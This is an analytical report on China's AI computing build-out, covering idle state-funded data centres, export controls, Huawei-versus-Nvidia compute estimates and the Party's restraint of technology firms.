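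The NDRC began to examine new projects more closely and banned small centres that rely on local government money. It wanted developers to have purchase contracts and meet minimum levels of use. The industry ministry also started work with the three state telecoms companies on a national cloud service to sell spare capacity. The service is technically difficult to build because some centres use Nvidia chips and others use Huawei's, which need different software.

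### What the idleness figures measure

The 80% figure spread widely after JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* applied it to Chinese data centres in general. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* ("China's compute glut is a false problem", 2026) objects that this mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. It also lists five meanings of "utilisation": how many racks contain equipment, how much of the equipment is switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the computing earns money.

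An estimate from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, is clearer about its method. AI centres had about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. But about 430,000 chips could provide that many available hours in a year. According to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) ("500 AI computing centres nationwide"), the Chinese chipmaker SMIC alone can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year. The estimate therefore probably leaves out most of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves, which are also the most heavily used.

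Another common figure, 30%, reflects chip speed as well as load. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) ("Beware the compute bubble") explains that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud got it by multiplying the average share of rated performance that chips deliver (60%) by their average load (50% of what it could be). The article concludes that 70% of the money spent on computing is wasted. But on Zhang's numbers only half the capacity is idle, and even well-run centres rarely get full rated speed from their chips.

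Guo contrasts the 36.8% with North America's data-centre vacancy rate of about 1%. The closest Chinese equivalent is the share of racks without equipment, which was 28.6% in June 2026. That is still far above 1%, but much lower than the 63% of chip-hours left idle.

### Is the capacity in use now?

Demand has grown since the boom. Chinese users' daily consumption of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the company's chips are idle. An article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) ("How to solve compute shortage and idleness at once"), reports that one leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing power.

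The idle capacity is concentrated in centres owned by local governments and small operators. Guo finds that most state-owned and western Chinese centres with around a thousand chips use 25 to 45% of their capacity, while the best centres of that size use 60 to 85%. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. The national figures combine centres from 2023 and 2024 with newer ones, so they can't show how many projects from the boom eventually found customers.

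Better management can raise usage at some underused centres. The Economic Daily describes one whose staff didn't know its software well and which ran far below capacity for a long time. After the manufacturer sent engineers to tune the system, utilisation rose above 80%.

Hayek's prediction fits this record well. Many centres have the wrong chips or are too far from their users, and many were designed for training new models when most customers now want to run existing ones. The Yicai editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) ("Using market mechanisms to fix the mismatch in computing supply") makes almost the same argument as Hayek. It argues that AI is changing so fast that it suits scattered trial and error by companies, not the large-scale construction that works in mature industries. Private owners also misjudge demand, but they allow for the risk by writing off their equipment quickly. Local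 government companies invested as though buying property that would earn a steady rent.

The choice of chips reflected policy as well as ignorance. According to Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favour domestic chips, and in November 2025 Reuters reported a formal instruction that new data centres with any state funding must use them. Some of the idle capacity results from giving Chinese chipmakers customers, and Beijing may think the trade-off worthwhile.

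The evidence for a soft budget constraint is more mixed. The 100 cancelled projects show that governments abandon some plans. The state doesn't rescue every company either. One in Sichuan that had borrowed against its AI chips went bankrupt, which hurt 15 leasing companies in the second quarter of 2026. But cancelling a planned project is much easier than closing a finished centre. Rhodium explains that Chinese banks prefer to renew bad loans because writing them off would reduce the profits they rely on for capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports a continuing rise in "zombie" companies, which stay open although they are unprofitable.

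Local governments also kept building after the NDRC's review. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. Shatian, a small coastal town, plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island (Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*).

Local officials have reason to build data centres that nobody uses, because their superiors judge them on the amount invested, the number of racks and the total computing power, according to Huxiu. Operators care instead about the price of a chip-hour and how many racks are full. Many cities also choose the same industries. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI as a priority in their five-year plans and 113 name semiconductors.

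Beijing calls the result "disorderly competition", a term it uses for both duplicated local projects and companies that sell below cost. Price wars have already reduced the labs' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Zhipu's fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%.

Xi warned against a disorderly rush into technology industries on a visit to Inner Mongolia in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). In November, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026) ("Computing supply must avoid a headlong rush"), published in the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, criticised local governments for buying chips without thinking about customers. It warned that failed centres could leave local state companies with long-term debts and even cause financial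 risk. The NDRC has also tightened approval for large new centres. More than two years after Shan's warning, the central government knows about the problem but has not removed the incentives that cause it.

### What earlier industrial policy achieved

Economists have measured similar waste in other industries. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, puts the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for favoured industries at about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates, using a model of the economy, that this support lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2% because it draws workers and capital away from more productive uses. A country might accept that loss to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, a benefit that productivity figures don't capture.

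Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied shipbuilding, which China made a priority in the 2000s. They used data on shipyards around the world and a model of when yards open, expand, build and close to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies. Government support greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but it also split the industry among too many yards and left capacity idle. Subsidies for production and investment made some sense as a way to gain market share, while subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful. The government would have got more for its money by supporting the more productive firms and spending more in slumps than in booms.

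Grants to build local computing centres look a lot like the wasteful subsidies for new shipyards, since they reward starting a project regardless of its quality. The Economic Daily recommends giving vouchers to users instead of subsidies to builders, so that demand decides which centres survive. Vouchers would bring some of the local knowledge Hayek described back into funding decisions. They would also reduce local officials' control over what gets built, which may be why so many officials still prefer to subsidise construction.

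### Is the waste worth it?

Supporters of state funding can accept all of this and still think the policy works. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that Beijing also used state capital to build up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries. Yang and Zhang argue that in solar, a strong industry can be worth the losses of individual firms.

The comparison with solar works better for chips than for data centres. Solar manufacturers learned to make cheaper panels by making more of them, and could export whatever China didn't need. Chipmakers may learn in the same way, and they receive most of the state's equity investment in AI. Owners learn much less from an idle data centre, and its chips lose value as better ones appear. The land, building and power connection last longer, so a future owner could put in new chips. Guo also reports that some advanced chips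 are still worth 70% of their original price after five years, but local governments mostly failed to buy those chips.

China can probably afford the waste. Rhodium expects AI to make up only 1.5 to 2% of all Chinese investment in 2027. But some of the cost falls on local governments that were already deep in debt.

### Could state finance outlast a slump?

In *The AI Financial Fault Line*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, Cytera (2026) argues that China's system may perform worse than America's in a boom but better in a slump. American AI depends on investors who can quickly change their minds. Suppliers such as Nvidia also help finance their customers, so losses could spread between companies. In China, state banks can refinance weak projects, and public agencies can keep buying from domestic suppliers. Cytera accepts that this wastes money but thinks China could keep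 gaining industrial experience while its competitors paused, which would make the soft budget constraint an advantage.

American companies had become more vulnerable by the summer of 2026. The five largest cloud companies' free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they borrowed heavily to make up for it. Investors also became less eager to lend. In February they ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every $1 these companies sold, but in July they ordered less than $2.

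But the most important Chinese companies in frontier AI also depend on markets. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined shortfall of 16 billion yuan after paying for their investments in the first half of 2026. Rhodium concludes that further growth in Chinese AI probably depends on the stock market, and that more aggressive state investment would go to chips rather than labs. Cytera's argument therefore applies mainly to chipmakers and data centres.

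AI shares fell sharply in the United States in November 2026. Shares in Chinese chip companies also fell, though the state supports their industry more than any other. On 25 November the chip designer Biren fell 24.7% in Hong Kong, Iluvatar CoreX fell 18.5% and the chipmaker Hua Hong fell 17.3%, according to Radar Digital.

Chinese politics seems to have made the fall worse. The fall came on the first day of trading after the Party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, its secretary in Shanghai, who had promoted the city's technology industry. The announcement named no companies, but the American fund manager KraneShares blamed the losses partly on uncertainty about Chen and partly on a wider decline in Asian AI shares. Investors in American AI companies face many other risks, but not the risk that the Party will investigate an official who promoted their industry.

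The fall in share prices doesn't refute Cytera's prediction that Chinese investment would continue through a long slump, and a few weeks are too short to test it. Private money was also still available in the United States, where Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share offering on 19 November, according to the Associated Press. That is more than half of what Rhodium expects China to spend on AI infrastructure in the whole year.

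American spending is also so far ahead that it would have to fall by more than 80% to reach China's 2026 level, and China would have to keep its own spending up in the meantime. It is less able to do so than it once was. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the data-centre network in the NDRC's draft plan would be funded mainly by central government bonds and state funds, when government debt was already forcing cuts elsewhere. A long slump could still help China catch up, particularly in chips, where the state seems most willing to keep spending.

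## Why has fast building not closed the gap in compute?

China is short of advanced chips, and extra power plants and data-centre buildings can't make up for the shortage. The main cause is export controls by the US and its allies, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Smaller budgets and some of Beijing's own decisions make the shortage worse.

### Whichever runs out first

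A data centre's usable compute is limited by its supply of chips or power, whichever runs out first. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts (MW) and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking. That is enough power for about 67,000 chips. If the owner can get only 30,000, 55 MW would go unused. The owner could then double the site's compute by doubling the number of chips, but could not increase it by adding power.

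Cheap electricity still helps data center operators that use inefficient chips. Huawei's chips do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, but an operator with power to spare can run more of them and pay the larger bill, provided it can get the extra chips.

The United States could have the opposite problem, with chips sitting idle because their power connections come too late.

### A large Chinese data centre, measured from space

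Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for the research group Epoch AI. Their estimate has five steps:

1. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof gives a rough idea of how much power the servers inside can use. From satellite images, Cottier and Bye identified four finished buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, and estimated that together they could supply 286 MW to their servers.
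2. Three of the four were running by August 2026, judging by signs such as moving fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the rate reported for the surrounding zone. That leaves 170 MW in use.
3. Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened suggest what is inside: about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100. The 910Cs therefore provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents (units equal to the output of one H100), and the older chips add a little more.
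5. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, but even the top of the interval is only about an eighth. Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found just two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

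By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips. Together they would provide around 690,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American site that could be exceptional in size.

Horinger was not built especially fast either. Its buildings took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, longer than many American ones.

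### Huawei against Nvidia

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences mean that Nvidia's output would provide roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's, or 23 million H100-equivalents compared with 880,000.

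A shortage of electricity explains almost none of this gap. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the servers for Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need less than 2 of the 543 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2025.

The tighter limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made memory of this kind will supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or smuggled in later. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

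The processors are also a problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. This is a sensible use of cheap power, but data moves more slowly between distant chips in such a large system. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well these systems work.

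Epoch AI also tried generous assumptions for 2030, with China making 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### How much compute China has altogether

The national gap is smaller than the gap between the two chipmakers, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source it could identify:

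| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, came to nearly the same total. About two-thirds of that compute comes from foreign suppliers. The largest single source is outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, so it did not depend on Chinese power plants or building permits.

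Newer figures are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. IFP expects 65% of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips.

Estimates of the American lead in compute vary with what they count. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts it at about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. IFP projects about 8 to 1 between the two countries and 10 to 1 between their top developers, but gives 16 to 1 for training compute.

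The ratio of compute between developers matters most for frontier models, because training them requires a company to gather a great many chips in one place. Local governments have spread much of China's compute over hundreds of data centres, so state direction may have added to the national total while doing little for the companies that train the best models.

### Why Chinese official counts look better

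The Hindu reported that in 2021 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) credited China with 52% of "smart" computing power and the United States with 19%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a later CAICT paper that puts China ahead by 39% to 31%. But Epoch AI put the US share of the world's AI compute at about 70% and China's at 15%, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025).

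China's count of its own compute seems reasonable. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official total of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) Huanqiu specifies that this total is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs just under one petaflop at that precision. The official total therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

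The count for the rest of the world is more doubtful. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives China's official total as of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops, or about 2.2 million H100s if the counting method was the same. If that were 39% of the world's AI compute, the world would have fewer than 6 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's sales data put the total at about 20 million.

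CAICT's method may explain some of the difference. The broader measure of national computing power in its 2024 blue book adds up six years of server shipments, including more than 21.9 million general-purpose servers that are of little use for large AI models. Counting shipments could also miss many of the chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres. The official ranking has since become more modest, and the government report with the 1.59 million figure places China second in the world.

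### What state money has done for chips

Beijing has invested in chipmaking through a national fund, known as the Big Fund, since 2014. The fund's third round, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan of capital. Cities and provinces added their own money, and some of the investments failed badly. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, planned a 128 billion yuan chip project and collapsed before production began. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that bought chip companies with borrowed money, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the Big Fund.

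But the same policy helped build companies that China now needs. SMIC makes Huawei's processors, and CXMT, a memory maker that the city of Hefei helped found, is starting to produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will use 100,000 silicon wafers a month for this memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Private investors might not have paid for such factories while Chinese firms could still buy better foreign chips.

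State money helps most when a Chinese company already knows roughly how to make something and needs to make much more of it, as is increasingly the case with memory chips. Advanced lithography is harder because it requires machines that no Chinese company can yet build, and larger subsidies won't necessarily produce them sooner.

### Rules that push firms towards Chinese chips

Beijing also creates demand for Chinese chips, for instance by requiring them in new data centres that receive state funding. This gives chipmakers guaranteed sales and feedback from users. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's. Geopolitechs argues that once developers have adapted to local software, Nvidia might be unable to win them back even if Washington lifted its export controls.

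Developers bear much of the burden of this learning. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A failed run wastes months, which can be long enough to lose a lead in AI.

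The software has probably improved since then. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

A Chinese order to buy Huawei chips slows developers down only if they could otherwise get better ones, so it changes less than it seems to when Washington blocks Nvidia's best products. The order also does little harm to companies that mainly run finished models, because that work is easier to move to new hardware than training is.

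Protecting Huawei would do more harm to China's AI labs if Beijing had to turn down foreign chips to do it. In January 2026 Washington began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP estimated that with chips of this generation, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money.

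So far the rules have probably done limited direct harm to the leading labs. The formal requirement covers state-funded data centres. Private companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad, and according to Epoch AI they still choose Nvidia when they can get it. The local computing centres that had to buy Chinese chips were less likely to train a frontier model anyway.

### How far behind the models are

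The best Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months, according to IFP's October 2026 report. Wang estimated six to nine months in November, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap may reach nine months.

A gap in months is the time it takes a Chinese model to match what an American model could already do. Its estimated length depends on the tests used. Qian and Liu cite a fall in the gap between the two countries' best models from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, an older exam of general knowledge. But by then the leading models all had similar scores on that exam, so it was of little use for comparing them on harder work such as long programming tasks. Such comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released.

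A gap of six to nine months is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. If American labs quadrupled their training compute every year, a rival with a sixteenth as much would be two years behind on compute alone. IFP attributes much of China's success to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that Chinese companies do this maliciously. Distillation is a cheap way to stay close behind a leader but much less useful for overtaking one.

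Chinese researchers have also learned to get more from each chip. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's research shifted towards compression and other ways of saving compute after the 2022 export controls. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers' use of open-source AI projects also rose much more than American developers' use did. The timing suggests that the controls contributed, although interest in open models was already growing in China.

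### The restrictions of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one in Malaysia. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia,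 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

Before the rule, IFP forecast that China's rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Without any rented compute, China would have 6 million in 2027 instead of 8.8 million, which is almost a third less but still more than it has now. The actual loss will probably be smaller, since Washington may grant some licences and some companies will evade the rule. The rule is also too recent to have affected the models that China has already released.

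American enforcement of export controls has been erratic, and the United States also has difficulty making a powerful company serve a national strategy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a row with Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

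### Export controls or China's own system?

Export controls explain most of China's weakness in making chips. They keep SMIC from buying the best machines and Huawei from buying the best memory, and no plan from Beijing could have replaced either within a few years. The controls explain less of the gap in total compute. Given Rhodium's spending forecasts, the United States would add nearly six times as much compute as China this year even if both countries could buy the same chips at the same price.

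This comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, since Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips. As IFP notes, DeepSeek's founder once said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was chip bans, but more recently he said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models.

DeepSeek also owes its start more to private decisions than to state planning. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 1,000 graphics chips by 2019 and later spent heavily on two data centres. At one point only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer wanted the chips for studying financial markets, so neither it nor officials had to foresee that they would be useful for language models.

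China's system adds to the shortage in smaller ways, mainly by scattering chips among local projects and making some buyers accept worse ones. US export controls are also partly a response to that system. Washington lets companies sell advanced chips freely to Japan and Germany but restricts sales to China because it sees the Party-led state and its army as a strategic rival.

Over the next few years, China's speed at building would matter much more if Washington loosened its controls on which chips China can buy. China has spare power and many data centres with empty racks, so it could put a large shipment of H200s to work sooner than a country that still had to connect new sites to the grid. CFR thinks such a shipment could let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

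## Why does the Party limit the power of firms, officials and the army, and what does that cost?

The Party limits the power of firms, officials and the army because any of them could help replace it. The best-measured harm is a fall in investment and in the number of new companies in the industries around China's internet giants, after the government began a crackdown on those giants in 2020. AI developers mostly escaped that campaign and may have gained from it. In 2026, however, Beijing undid the sale of an AI company to an American buyer, and reports emerged that the authorities were restricting where leading AI staff can travel.

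### What a ruler without elections has to fear

Politicians who are voted out usually lose only their jobs, and they can run again. Nobody can vote China's leaders out, so anyone who wanted to remove them would need money, followers or weapons. Most billionaires, provincial leaders and generals probably have no such plan. But everyone in a one-party state has a reason to profess loyalty, so the leaders can't easily tell who is loyal. They are safer if they stop any group from gaining the means to defy them.

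The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how Chinese people gained much personal freedom as the private economy grew, but never the freedom to organise independently. The Party learned from the 1989 protests and the collapse of the Soviet Union to deal with grievances early. When officials notice a group that could become a threat, they decide whether to accommodate it, bring it under state control or suppress it. They also have to keep the economy growing, because prosperity does much to keep the public quiet.

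The history of Stone, China's first private computer company, helps explain why a successful firm might worry the Party. Wan Runnan and other engineers founded it in 1984. It soon overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, and government ministries were among its first customers. In 1989 Wan supported the student protesters. After the army crushed the movement, he fled abroad and helped lead an opposition group in exile.

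### A model of rulers who block new technology

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this fear mathematically. In their model, a ruler may refuse a technology that would make the country richer and raise tax revenue, because it could also make the ruler easier to replace. The technology may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners in the nineteenth century. It may also cause unrest in unfamiliar places, so the ruler no longer knows which regions to watch.

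The model works in three steps:

1. The ruler allows or blocks a new technology, which would multiply output by α.
2. Chance then decides how much it would cost the citizens to replace the ruler. The average cost, as a share of output, is μ if the ruler allowed the technology and γμ if the ruler blocked it. The actual cost can be up to 0.5 higher or lower. A high μ means the ruler has a large advantage over challengers, and a γ above 1 means that new technology erodes this advantage.
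3. The citizens replace the ruler if they would be better off. A new ruler always allows the technology, so citizens whose ruler blocked it have an extra reason to want a change.

The ruler's probability of staying in power is therefore ½ + μ after allowing the technology and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking it, with both kept between 0 and 1. Since tax revenue grows with output, the ruler allows the technology if α times the first probability is at least as large as the second.

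Suppose the technology would raise output by 20% (α = 1.2) and blocking it would triple the ruler's advantage (γ = 3). Three rulers with different advantages would then choose as follows:

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if allowed | Chance of survival if blocked | Payoff if allowed | Payoff if blocked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Allow |
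| 0.2 (middling) | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Block |
| 0.5 (secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Allow |

The weak ruler allows the technology because citizens would probably replace a ruler who didn't. The secure ruler can't lose power either way, so allows it for the extra revenue. Only the middling ruler, who has a good chance of keeping power but could lose it, blocks the technology, giving up growth to protect that power. With these numbers, rulers block it whenever μ is between about 0.17 and 0.33.

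A foreign rival can lead the middling ruler to allow the technology instead of blocking it. Suppose the ruler has a 60% chance of avoiding a successful invasion after allowing it and a 50% chance after blocking it, because a richer country is harder to defeat. The payoffs become 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.50 for allowing it and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 for blocking it.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block new technology when office brings them large rewards that don't depend on it, and less likely when workers are well educated. They use the model to explain why Britain's landowners, who were secure, did not resist industry in the nineteenth century, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who feared for their position, opposed even railways. They call this explanation speculative. If it is correct, Xu Chenggang is only partly right that industrial revolutions rest on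 democratic capitalism, because a secure aristocracy allowed the first one.

In the model, political security and a powerful foreign rival both favour innovation. The Party looks secure and has a powerful rival in the United States, so the model doesn't predict that China will block AI, even though its government is authoritarian. But nobody can measure μ for China, and leaders who remember 1989 may feel less secure than they look.

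Two of the model's assumptions also fit China poorly. In the model, a ruler can only allow or block a technology, but the Party can allow a technology and restrain its owners. The model also assumes that new technology never strengthens a ruler's hold on power, but cameras and data have made it much easier for the Party to find its opponents. The theory is most useful for predicting where the Party will impose restraints. They should be heaviest on companies with independent influence over money or public opinion, and lightest on technologies that China needs for its rivalry with the United States.

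### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators for using outdated methods. Within two weeks, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Over the next two years Ant had to sell half its lending business to state companies, and Ma gave up control of Ant.

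Next, in April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for abusing its dominant position, according to CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021). The fine was three times the previous record, and Caixin Global (2021) reports that Alibaba accepted it "with sincerity" the day it was announced. The campaign then spread to the ride-hailing firm DiDi, which disappeared from app stores after it sold shares in New York and later paid a fine of more than $1 billion. The government also made private tutoring companies become non-profits.

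Some of this was ordinary regulation. In a DigiChina (2023) forum of specialists, published as the campaign wound down, a lecturer at Leiden University argues that "rectification" is a better word than "crackdown". The collapse of online lending between individuals had already cost investors, many of them ordinary people, about 800 billion yuan, so regulators had reason to worry about Ant. Officials had also announced many of their plans for internet companies in 2018 and 2019. The lecturer points out that companies such as Tencent and DiDi would not have suffered too if the aim had been only to humble Ma.

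The campaign therefore protected borrowers, banks and the merchants whom Alibaba had pressed to sell only on its site. It also protected the Party from a popular billionaire willing to criticise its regulators in public. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered, because acting against Ant served both. But the method was unusually harsh. American antitrust cases against Google and Meta have taken years, and the companies could fight them in court. China's regulator investigated and fined Alibaba in under four months.

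Shareholders lost the most money. eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* puts the 2021 fall in the value of Chinese shares at $1 trillion. New hiring at the top ride-hailing, shopping, gaming and social media companies was also down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier, according to data cited by a Rhodium Group analyst in the DigiChina forum. Technology companies elsewhere were hiring rapidly at the time.

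The most careful study, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, examined smaller companies in 168 industries from 2020 to 2022. Before the government issued new antitrust guidelines in February 2021, 41 of these industries had close ties to giants such as Alibaba and Tencent. The study compares how these industries and the other 127 changed after the guidelines, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. In the 41 industries, the number of investments per month fell by 22.7% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.4%.

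Early-stage funding fell most, and the start-ups that did appear were less likely to resemble the big platforms. Rong and colleagues think investors held back because they no longer knew which business models the government would tolerate. Competition law is supposed to have the opposite effect, because weakening dominant firms should leave more room for newcomers.

The comparison may overstate the total loss. If an investor moved money from an affected industry to an unaffected one, the gap between the two groups would widen even though total investment in China hadn't fallen. Some of this probably happened, since Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the guidelines from that of other measures that hit the same companies in the same months, such as the new data laws.

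Such a shift may have helped AI. The campaign left chips, robotics, business software and biotechnology almost untouched, as the theory predicts for technologies that matter to the rivalry with the United States. Another contributor to the forum, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Alibaba and Baidu responded by investing more in AI and chip design. Engineers who might have worked on shopping apps may have moved into those fields too, though nobody seems to have measured this.

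The crackdown also did lasting harm to AI. It was one reason why private investors, whose money the leading AI labs depend on, retreated from Chinese venture capital. They had seen the government stop a record share sale at the last moment. A weak economy and American restrictions also played a part.

### Party committees and special shares

The Party also has quieter ways to influence companies. Chinese law requires any company with at least three Party members to set up a Party organisation. According to MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020), an official survey found these organisations in 48.3% of private firms in 2018, up from 35.6% in 2012. Most firms without one said they employed too few Party members. Among the 500 largest private companies, the share was 92.4%.

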